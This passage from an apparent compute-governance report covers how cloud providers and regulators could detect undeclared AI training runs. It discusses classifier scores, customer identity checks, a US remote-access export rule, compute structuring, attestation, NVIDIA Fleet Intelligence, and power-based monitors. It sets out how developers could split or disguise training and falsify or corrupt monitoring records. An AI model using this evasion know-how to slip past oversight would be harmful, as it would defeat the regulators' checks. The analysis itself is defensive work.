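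Rahman and Tajdari weighted their data as if training and other work were equally common, so the classifier's score overstates the probability that a particular customer is training when training is rarer than that. With 100 undeclared training jobs among 10,000 others, a score of 90% would correspond to a probability of about 8%, and a score of 99% to about 50%. A provider should adjust the score for how common training is before showing it to anyone who might act on it.

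A flag should therefore start a review instead of stopping the job automatically, as the ledger does at the cap. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. The provider checks whether the job is large enough to matter, whether readings are missing and whether the customer has already declared it as training.
2. It asks the customer for an explanation, much as a bank asks about an unusual payment. The customer might show job logs, or evidence that it trained several small models instead of one large one.
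3. Until the customer answers, the provider provisionally counts the flagged hours as training. If the explanation holds up, it removes them from the total.
4. If the customer doesn't answer or the explanation conflicts with the records, the provider limits further use and refers the case to the regulator.

Heim and colleagues propose most of these responses, including declarations, follow-up checks and limits on a suspicious job during an investigation. Provisional counting would make a false flag less harmful, because the job would keep running and the customer would only temporarily lose some of the room under its cap.

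The provider should set the deadline for a reply based on how fast the job could reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 1,024 H100s would take about 286 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the provider can give the customer two weeks to reply. 20,000 H100s would take about 15 days, so the customer should have to reply within a day or two.

The provider should record the outcome of each review and use it to retrain the classifier. It should also review a small random sample of large jobs that were never flagged, since reviewing only flagged jobs can't show how much training the classifier misses.

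## Identifying customers and adding up their use across accounts and providers

Legal thresholds apply to a model or a company, but providers keep records by account. A provider can therefore meter every job correctly and recognise all of the training, yet still miss a large run because the developer rented under several names. Linking accounts to the model or company requires know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it, and a way to add up records from different providers.

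### Finding the owner behind an account

Cloud providers already collect a lot of identifying information. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, access times and device identifiers. These identify whoever opened the account, but a different organisation may own the trained model.

Suppose Example Labs rents 5,000 H100s from one provider in its own name. A subsidiary with a different name rents from a second provider, and a reseller supplies Example Labs with machines that belong to a third. A thorough check would cover four things:

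| What the provider checks | Possible evidence | What it could miss otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Company registration, identity of a responsible officer | An invented company |
| Ownership and control | Shareholder records, rights to appoint directors, funding agreements | Subsidiaries and shell companies that look unrelated |
| Source of payment | The bank account that pays the invoices | A backer who doesn't appear in the ownership records |
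| End user | The reseller's customer list, a declaration of who will receive the model | A developer that works through a reseller or contractor |

The person who controls a company may not be its main owner. Banking rules commonly set the threshold for identifying owners at 25%, so an investor with 20% and the right to appoint most of the directors would fall below it. A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, may also have a nominal owner with no real say. Providers can also check whether an order fits the customer's business. Renting 5,000 H100s for 30 days at $2 per GPU-hour costs $7.2 million, so a new company with two employees and no products should be able to explain where the money comes from.

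The end customer is harder to identify behind a contractor than behind a reseller. A reseller's customer list shows who used the machines it resold, but a contractor runs the training job itself, so only the destination of the finished model shows that the work was for someone else.

Most customers rent only a few chips, so full checks on all of them would be excessive. A provider could verify every customer's legal identity and investigate ownership only when a customer and its known affiliates together hold more than, say, 100 accelerators. If the count excluded affiliates, a customer could avoid the ownership check by opening another account.

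### The US rule on remote access

An American export control that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how such checks work in practice. Since October 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence to buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to the growth of data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

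In May 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the 2024 proposal on cloud customers' identities, warned suppliers about cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms. It treated this as a red flag for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A later rule on chip exports required licence applicants to show that the buyer would screen out unauthorised remote users. Applicants also had to list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China and Russia, according to BIS. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that licence requirements follow the parent company's headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needs a licence too (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

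The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies these ideas to rented compute. It concerns companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, these "covered" companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to transfers of chips within a foreign country.

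This is the limit of about 760 H100s from the earlier example, or 334 B200s by the National Law Review's count. It restricts how fast covered companies can train but doesn't cap the total compute they use for training.

The limit applies to the capacity available to covered companies, whatever the size of the data centre, so a data centre with 50,000 chips could rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company without reaching it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a count of the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests that separate customers count together. Three covered customers with 300 H100s each would have about 14.2 million TPP between them. To calculate that total, the operator has to know who owns every customer.

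It also has to include "linked data centres". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that these are separate sites networked to operate as one pooled resource. The link can be digital, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's machines between two buildings that share work.

### What suppliers and data centres have to ask

A rule that depends on knowledge can reward people for not asking questions. BIS addresses this in two ways. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes, and a data centre's refusal or inability to answer counts against the supplier. In practice, a chip supplier would work through these steps:

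1. It asks the data centre which checks it makes on its customers and whether any covered person or company directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
2. It works out how much capacity covered companies have, or will have, across linked sites.
3. If the answer is above 12 million TPP, it applies for a licence. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping, because BIS will otherwise presume that it knew.
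4. If no licence is necessary, it tells the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

The supplier therefore has to learn about its customer's customers, and sometimes one step further. Holland & Knight report that the rule extends to a customer outside the covered countries that trains models for a covered company, takes part in that training or supplies the company with models. The rule thus applies to contractors as well as resellers. According to a National Law Review (2026) summary, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks.

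The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre starts giving covered companies more than the permitted access, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. According to WilmerHale, this applies to whoever has the hardware, even if that company had no part in importing it. An operator can't rely on a check done at sign-up, because a Chinese company might buy the customer later. Rechecking ownership at each renewal, and whenever a customer asks for much more capacity, would be a sensible minimum.

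Data centres that already provided significant compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. WilmerHale finds this part unclear because BIS doesn't define "significant" separately from the 12 million TPP limit or say which prohibition the licence would exempt the data centre from.

### Gaps in the rule

The licence requirement doesn't apply to compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as in an online shop or a video app. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. A supplier relying on this exemption has to report the arrangement to BIS.

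This exclusion is difficult to verify. Recommender systems need training too, so distinguishing training from inference doesn't settle whether a customer's machines qualify. The operator would need to know what the model does and that nothing else runs on those machines. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, this company is probably ByteDance. If BIS accepted a broad declaration from such a customer, a large share of the rented compute could remain outside the licence requirement. Requiring separate clusters for recommender systems, with a right to inspect them, would be safer.

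The rule also leaves out data centres inside the US, because it covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in the US that a Malaysian provider would need a licence to offer it. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point.

The rule also doesn't require anyone to add up the capacity a customer gets from unrelated providers, though each operator knows how much it supplies. If a customer connected machines at several providers, the sites might count as linked, but an operator might not know about the connection. Finding it would require the providers to report customers under a common identity.

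### Arguments over authority and effect

It's uncertain whether BIS had the power to issue all of this. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote use of chips through cloud services. The bill has some bipartisan support but hasn't become law, which makes it awkward for BIS to argue that it already had this authority.

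BIS replies that part of the restriction is not new. It reads the October 2023 ban on exporting chips "for" a covered company as also covering cases where that company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it had more than 50% of the total compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS seems to have a stronger case for attaching conditions to chips that a supplier is about to export than for regulating the rental of chips that arrived years ago.

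A rule like the 2024 proposal could cover the data centres in Virginia because it would apply to American cloud providers, but it wouldn't by itself limit anyone's capacity. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute over authority, but BIS would still need a detailed rule on whom to check and how much compute to allow.

The case for restricting remote access depends on how much rented compute matters. ChinaTalk estimates that it makes up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what China can use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In its model, every 10 percentage points of that rented compute the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by five or six months. ChinaTalk calls these figures rough, and in April it put the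 rented share of all Chinese compute at over a third.

Leakage could reduce the effect considerably. ChinaTalk gives the example of Megaspeed, an intermediary that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation, though that isn't proof of an offence. Purchases this large show how much can depend on checking one intermediary properly.

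The main practical objection is the cost of checking customers. BIS expects only about a hundred extra licence applications a year, but a data centre has to do these checks to find out whether it needs to apply. The limit is also low enough to include large inference services, so some of the checking has nothing to do with training. The checks on owners and intermediaries are the part worth copying in a compute cap. A domestic cap could use them without the nationality test, since an American developer can also divide its use among subsidiaries.

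### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means splitting or altering workloads so that none appears to cross a regulatory threshold. The name comes from banking, where customers sometimes break up a large transaction to avoid a reporting requirement. Seferis and Fist describe three kinds:

| Kind | What the developer does | What a single provider records | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
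| Sequential | Trains one model in stages, under different accounts or at different providers | A medium-sized job that starts and ends normally | Common ownership, and a partly trained model that moves from one job to the next |
| Parallel | Trains one model in several places at once | One of several medium-sized jobs | Common ownership, overlapping dates and data exchange between the jobs |
| Disguised | Makes training resemble other work | A large job that doesn't look like training | Total compute, speed and network bandwidth |

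Seferis and Fist consider sequential structuring the easiest kind because it changes the logistics but almost none of the technical work. It can also happen innocently. For example, a developer might change providers because the first has no free machines or the second is cheaper. The records should therefore be added up regardless of the developer's intent, and motive can be considered later, if someone finds an undeclared total above the threshold.

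### Two algorithms for detecting it

Seferis and Fist propose one algorithm to classify individual jobs and another to combine them. The first labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as training. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total operations, FLOP/s, and bandwidth between servers with fixed thresholds. The job is "training" if it reaches all three thresholds, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none.

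The limits have to allow for jobs that belong together. If the law applies at 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ for a single job. They set the speed limit so low that a developer below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time other developers would have moved on. Three years is about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, so for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP the limit would be

10²⁶ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

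At 40% utilisation, about 2,700 H100s reach this speed.

The combining algorithm takes one customer's potential training jobs and examines every period between the start of the earliest and the end of the last. It adds up jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data. It then checks mixtures of the two. If the combined operations reach the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches the speed limit, it marks the customer for inspection.

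Suppose Example Labs trains one model in the following four jobs, without declaring the total:

| Job | Account holder | Provider | Days | H100s | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Example Labs | A | 1–60 | 15,000 | 3.08 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | A subsidiary | B | 61–120 | 16,000 | 3.28 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | Example Labs | A | 121–180 | 12,000 | 2.46 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | A reseller | C | 121–180 | 10,000 | 2.05 × 10²⁵ |
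| Total | | | | | 1.09 × 10²⁶ |

Every job is far above the 10²⁴ limit, so the sorting algorithm flags all four. But provider A can add up only jobs 1 and 3, which come to 5.54 × 10²⁵. If a regulator receives reports from A and B and knows that the subsidiary belongs to Example Labs, it gets 8.82 × 10²⁵, which is still below the 10²⁶ threshold. The total passes the threshold only when the reseller names its customer and the data exchange shows that jobs 3 and 4 belong together.

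The speed test would flag all four jobs for inspection anyway, because even the smallest runs at almost four times the limit. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, this test is probably the most valuable part of the method, since it doesn't depend on linking every account. But it would also flag a company that only serves a chatbot from 3,000 H100s. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, and they expect few enough customers at this scale to keep the number of inspections manageable.

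Once an inspection starts, the regulator has to find out whether the jobs contributed to one model. A customer's total compute can't show this, because the customer might have trained four unrelated models. Records of which saved weights each job started from would show it, and would also let an honest developer quickly explain a large total.

A provider can first add up the operations from all of a customer's jobs and look for connections between the jobs only if that sum reaches the threshold. This works because adding a job can only raise the total. A literal reading of the combining algorithm suggests trying every possible group of jobs, which is unnecessary and would mean checking about a trillion groups for 40 jobs.

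A running sum would also fix a weakness in the combining algorithm, which ignores jobs that the sorting algorithm has labelled "non-training", however many a customer has. Small jobs should still count towards the customer's accelerator-hours, even if nobody inspects them individually.

Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training requires. This argument is good for the test of total operations but weaker for bandwidth, because some training methods need less communication. Even so, a job that reaches the limit on operations or speed is still flagged. Their analysis is entirely theoretical and they didn't run the algorithms on cloud records, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

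### How well the assumptions hold

The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can train frontier models. This is plausible for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but much less so for one part of a divided run or for a lower threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that hundreds of data centres may be large enough to power 10,000 H100s. Many of these belong to the same companies or do other work, but the estimate still casts doubt on the limit of ten. Developers with their own clusters also add to the number of organisations that would have to report.

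Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers isn't important, which is mostly true for a central system. If each company reports to one regulator, a hundred companies need only a hundred connections. If companies compared records directly instead, ten companies would have 45 pairs to coordinate, and a hundred would have 4,950.

Shared reporting is a much bigger assumption because most of it doesn't exist. Seferis and Fist want providers to report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. But providers have to use the same identifier for the same customer, or the regulator can't add up that customer's jobs. If each provider made the identifier from the account name, a subsidiary's account would get a different identifier from its parent company's, and their jobs would be counted separately.

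A better identifier would refer to the legal entity and record its ultimate parent. Banks already use a similar one, the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that can be linked to information about parent companies. Providers could send the regulator only the code, the dates, the accelerator-hours and the chip type, while the regulator held the list that connects codes to names. Competing clouds then wouldn't need to show each other their customer lists.

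International reporting is more a political problem than a technical one. The US, the EU and China would need compatible rules and some willingness to exchange data about their own companies. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers might start voluntarily. Voluntary reporting could help with customers who have nothing to hide, but a developer that doesn't want its use added up would choose a provider that doesn't take part.

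The weakest assumption is that the data exchange will be visible. In ordinary 16-bit training, copies of a model with 500 billion parameters exchange about 1 terabyte per step, or 100,000 terabytes over 100,000 steps. An alarm set at a thousandth of that, 100 terabytes, would leave a wide margin. Seferis and Fist rely on experiments with DiLoCo that reduced communication about 500-fold. That reduction would bring the total down to 200 terabytes, still above the alarm level, but methods that also compress each exchange could bring it below.

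Those experiments involved models with at most about a billion parameters, but training over the internet has since grown. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* by Rahman (2026) describes a model with 72.7 billion parameters that took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is about 200 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it doesn't prove that the largest models can be trained this way, but a regulator shouldn't assume they can't.

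Traffic between sites is also becoming less suspicious. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) write in *Pooling Europe's compute* that, until recently, frontier training had to take place at a single site. They examine distributed training as a way for Europe to combine smaller sites that lack the power or chips to train a frontier model alone. If public research projects start to work this way, data exchange will help to show that jobs are connected but will provide little evidence of whether anyone is evading a rule.

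Seferis and Fist say their method fails for training that requires almost no communication between its parts. They suggest following research on such training closely and moving to checks in the hardware if it becomes practical. Ansari cites a stronger objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. This goes too far for today's large runs, which still depend on scarce chips and a great deal of money, but it is a fair warning against relying on network traffic alone.

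Adding up compute by customer can miss "decentralised" training, in which members of a community contribute hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this from training across several clusters. If hundreds of volunteers train one model, each customer's total may be small, even if everyone gives their real name. The regulator would have to add up the compute by model, with the project's coordinator reporting the total.

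### Checks on small, scattered sites

Rahman's simulations, which extrapolate well beyond published experiments, suggest that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed existing training thresholds with many small sites that current and proposed rules wouldn't require it to register. Providers' records may not help if the developer owns the hardware, so Rahman looks mainly at checks that work outside the cloud. The paper rates them separately against private groups and governments:

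| Check | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, not measurements. Rahman doesn't recommend monitoring internet traffic, because encrypted training data can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Rahman also doesn't recommend capping household internet speeds, because that would affect everyone.

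Heim and colleagues also suggest a chip registry, which is particularly useful against scattered training because such training is less efficient and needs more chips for the same result. The November export rule creates a small part of such a registry. Suppliers can send chips to US-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the new country licence, but every month they must report the buyer, its ultimate parent, the product, the TPP and the quantity.

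A chip could also help confirm its location by answering a signed request from a server at a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the server gets a reply one millisecond after sending the request, the chip can't be more than about 150 kilometres away. Rahman acknowledges that many existing chips lack the necessary firmware and will remain in use for years. A registry would therefore have to begin with ordinary sales records and a search for chips that buyers already have.

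Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would require sites to register based on speed alone, with a limit equal to 16 H100s. Rahman would also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A site would have to register if it exceeded either limit. Memory determines how large a model a site can hold, and chips differ in how much memory they have for a given speed, so adding the memory limit changes which sites have to register.

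*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an April summary from MIRI, where Rahman works, estimates that the change would nearly double an evader's costs, but Rahman's paper the following month estimates an increase of roughly 50% for a model at the EU threshold. Both estimate that the evader would need about five times as many sites, which may matter more than the added cost because each extra site is another that could be discovered.

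The burden may be higher than Rahman's "low" rating suggests. Rahman notes that a standard server with 640 gigabytes of memory, the total for eight H100s, would be exempt. But eight B200s with 192 gigabytes each have 1,536 gigabytes and are faster than 16 H100s, so a university that bought one such server would have to register it under either limit. For sites of that size, registration could be a short online form, with closer monitoring only for larger sites.

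Financial records can connect sites that have different owners on paper. A developer has to buy chips, rent premises and pay staff, and the same bank account or lender may fund several companies. Financial records can also connect rented machines. The four jobs in the earlier example used 76 million accelerator-hours, which would cost about $153 million at $2 per hour. Investigators could ask who supplied that money even if the developer had given each provider a different company name. Banks already look for customers who split up large transactions, so regulators could adapt their methods.

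Whistleblowers become more useful as an operation spreads out, because more people have to install and maintain the equipment. Rahman recommends a programme like the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which offers people who report violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would use the same approach for violations of chip export rules. Unauthorised training would need a separate programme, because a developer can break a training limit with chips it bought legally.

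Rewards are much less effective against a government that runs the operation itself and can punish people who talk. Short-notice inspections could help if the country has agreed to them. Finding one site may produce evidence about the others, and Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites together so that the rest of the operation can't continue.

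## Checking records that a tenant or operator could falsify

Adding up a developer's use gives the right total only if each record is true. The records a regulator can trust depend on whether the dishonest party is a tenant on rented machines or an operator that controls a whole site, such as a company training on its own cluster. If a provider and its tenant collude, a regulator should treat them as one dishonest operator.

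### Which records stay credible

A tenant with administrator rights on a server can make a busy chip look idle by replacing the driver, the monitoring agent or the job database. It can't reach the provider's allocation records, the power meter in the rack or the network switch. A paid invoice is also strong evidence of the tenant's accelerator-hours, because the provider would lose revenue by understating them and the tenant would dispute a bill that overstated them.

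When one company owns the site, nobody has that opposing interest. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software could make up readings, or replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the replayed readings did come from permitted work.

The remaining evidence is held by third parties, and includes the chip maker's sales records, bank payment records and the electricity company's meter readings. This evidence is coarse and has gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring depends on the electricity company's cooperation and that an operator can generate its own power.

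| Record | Tenant is dishonest | Operator is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from software on the server | Not credible | Not credible |
| Job records from the orchestrator | Credible if the provider runs it | Not credible |
| Allocated hours | Credible | Not credible alone |
| Rack power and network traffic | Credible | Not credible if the operator owns the meters |
| A chip's signed statement of its identity and firmware | Credible if the checker trusts the maker | Weaker, because the operator can tamper with the chip |
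| Sales, bank and electricity records | Credible but coarse | Credible but coarse |
| An inspector's own sensor | Credible | Credible if the operator can't interfere with it |

### Meters out of reach and logs that expose changes

The simplest way to stop a tenant from falsifying readings is to take them where the tenant has no access. Container isolation has had serious flaws that let programs reach the host, so a provider should never rely only on a meter that shares a kernel with the tenant's program. The provider can compare the monitoring agent's readings with the rack's power and the switch's traffic. If the agent reports idle chips while the rack draws full power all day, the provider should count those hours as if the chips had run at peak speed.

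The provider could still edit its own log later. An append-only log exposes such edits by including in each entry a cryptographic hash of the previous entry. The hash is a short code calculated from the entry's data, and any change to the data gives a different code.

In the earlier example, entry 4127 recorded 1,000 H100s running for an hour. If someone later changed that to 500, the entry would no longer match the hash stored in entry 4128. They could hide the change by recalculating the hashes in entry 4128 and every later entry, so the provider also has to send the latest hash to the regulator and the customer, perhaps every hour. The recalculated hashes would not match the ones already sent.

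With hourly hashes, a company has to decide to hide a run while it is happening, and can't wait until a regulator asks about it a year later. But a hash can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, or a machine that the provider never logged.

### Signed readings, secure boot and attestation

A meter can sign each reading with a private key stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check which device sent the reading and that nobody has changed it since. Each reading also needs a counter and a time, or someone could resend an old one. But if the operator controls the program that supplies the numbers to be signed, false numbers will have valid signatures too.

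The checker therefore needs evidence about the program as well. Secure boot provides some of it. When a chip starts, a small piece of code that the maker has fixed in the hardware checks the signature on the firmware before running it. The firmware checks the next program in the same way, and the chip refuses to run anything that fails. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check the result:

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
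2. The chip calculates hashes of its firmware and settings, called measurements. It signs them and the random number with a key that depends on a secret the maker built into the chip.
3. The verifier uses the maker's certificate to check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. The random number shows that the reply isn't an old one.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware.
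5. If everything matches, the verifier accepts the chip or lets the job start.

A provider could count a job in the compute ledger at measured utilisation if the server passes attestation, and at full peak if it doesn't. For this to work, the attestation has to cover the operating system and the monitoring agent as well as the chip, and the tenant must not have administrator rights over the agent.

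Passing attestation shows that the machine loaded approved software, but it doesn't rule out bugs in that software or physical tampering by the machine's owner. Ansari describes a large but narrowing gap between the attestation that clouds already use and a version that could withstand attacks by a government that holds the chips.

### How confidential computing hides work and proves facts about it

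Confidential computing runs a program in a protected environment whose memory the host operating system, the hypervisor and even the hardware's owner can't read. The provider still knows how many hours it allocated, so its upper bound on a customer's compute doesn't change.

The same hardware can also attest which program is running in the protected environment. Ansari explains that a developer could use this to prove facts to a regulator without revealing its model or data. For instance, the developer could show that its training compute stayed below a threshold or that it didn't use a prohibited dataset. The developer and regulator might agree on a small program that counts parameters and training tokens. For the earlier 500-billion-parameter example, the program could report a signed total of 10²⁶ FLOP and keep everything else private.

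Such a proof covers only the work inside the protected environment. To look for training outside it, the regulator has to compare the signed total with all the accelerator-hours the developer held and ask about any large remainder.

Ansari thinks using confidential computing this way on AI chips still needs research. Citing a 2025 report, Ansari writes that existing versions didn't support jobs that run on several GPUs. NVIDIA planned to add that support in its next generation, so the finding may be out of date. Still, proving facts about thousands of chips at once is much harder than proving them about one server.

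The security record is also mixed. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's early protected environment for processors, and variations in a chip's power use or timing can leak secrets from such environments. If someone breaks a cryptographic method built into the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would expand its export-control checks by requiring "neoclouds" (specialised GPU clouds) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. The company says the service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier reported that cloud companies in the region had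 to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners.

The service depends on the agent that an operator installs on each GPU server. NVIDIA describes it as read-only and has published its source code. The agent sends readings on power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, errors and the links between chips. The dashboard also shows each machine's driver and operating-system versions, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's software has used a chip's readings and network delays to estimate where the chip is.

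Fleet Intelligence also attests the chips, daily or on demand. Each GPU signs its measurements, and an NVIDIA service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA supports this check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older H100 and H200 can send readings but can't be checked this way.

A pass means that the GPU is genuine and its configuration matches what NVIDIA expects, but not that the utilisation readings are true. NVIDIA describes signatures for the integrity measurements, while the other readings pass through an agent on a machine the operator administers. Publishing the agent's code lets anyone inspect it but doesn't prove that an operator is running that version.

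Attested identity could still help against smuggling. US prosecutors have accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of NVIDIA-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers and false paperwork, and the real machines were moved on after inspections. A dummy can't produce a genuine chip's signature, and a daily check would reveal chips that had stopped responding. An inspector would still have to find out whether they had been moved or only switched off.

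Jacobs notes that NVIDIA can't use the service to disable a chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A data centre could keep all its chips where it declared them and rent them to a company that needs a licence, so the new US rule on remote access still depends on checks of customers and their owners.

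The announcement also left the start date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusing unknown, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* reports that NVIDIA will also carry out physical checks after delivery but hasn't disclosed any penalties. The company says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is small compared with the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s that Chinese companies may be renting.

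### Electrical sensors on a single chip

An inspector can avoid the operator's software altogether by measuring electricity. Gargiulo and Kulp identified work on one H200 using a probe that took ten million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and their classifier was 97% accurate on models it hadn't seen in training.

They then recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested whether a classifier trained on any three could detect the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the kinds, but only between 48% and 88% for the kind that mixed inference with low-rank adaptation. Adding a check for the brief drop in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%.

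The probe prevents forged readings, because the operator would have to change the workload itself to change the current. It requires physical access to the machine and probably continuous monitoring on site.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) uses a chip's supply current to check what its operator declared it would do. The verifier records the current that the declared work draws, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from that record. The monitor needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate how someone might cheat.

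Kimpson tested this on one H200 by hiding short episodes of training within ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The rate for busy chips is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the declared work.

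An incomplete reference recording causes false alarms, which are easy to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. It is much more dangerous if the operator trains while the verifier is recording, because the monitor can then treat training as normal. In Kimpson's tests, a small share of training in the recording was enough to make the monitor miss some hidden training completely, while still raising no alarm on declared work.

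An honest mistake can have the same effect. Kimpson's method uses one set of recordings to describe normal work and another to set the alarm level. When only the second set included idle time, the alarm level rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

A verifier therefore has to run work that it knows is training and check whether the monitor flags it. In that last case, the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, while the working one flagged 100%, so a single test would have exposed the fault. The test work also has to resemble the hidden work that the verifier is worried about, because a monitor with a slightly corrupt reference still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed training that shared the chip with inference.

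Kimpson also recommends witnessing the reference recording and spreading it over several days. In a rough check, references from a single session wrongly flagged an average of 29% of the same kind of work done on other days.

An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and that work could be a scientific simulation. The experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters and did not test disguises adapted to evade this monitor. A cloud with thousands of customers would have far more kinds of work to declare and record.

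### A power meter for the whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so a single meter on the building's power supply is attractive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that uses the rhythm of the chips' power, which rises and falls about once a second in a large training run. The rhythm drifts when slow or overheating chips hold up the others, and the software tracks it with a method from sonar.

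In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings and gave false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings per second, so ordinary billing meters, which typically record energy every 15 or 30 minutes, are far too slow.

Only one of eight disguises defeated the software, by greatly varying the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also made learning less efficient, so a developer needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

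Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 10-megawatt AI site has no distinctive power signature from outside. Kimpson and colleagues could also be right, because they assume a fast meter at a known site, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten were considering how to find unknown sites by their electricity use. But in the simulations, the largest run uses 90% of the site's peak AI power, and a run on a tenth of the chips would be harder to detect. The simulations also mostly leave out any smoothing of the power before it reaches the meter, although data centres have their own reasons to smooth it. Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger an alarm.

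### How much computation a power trace can hide

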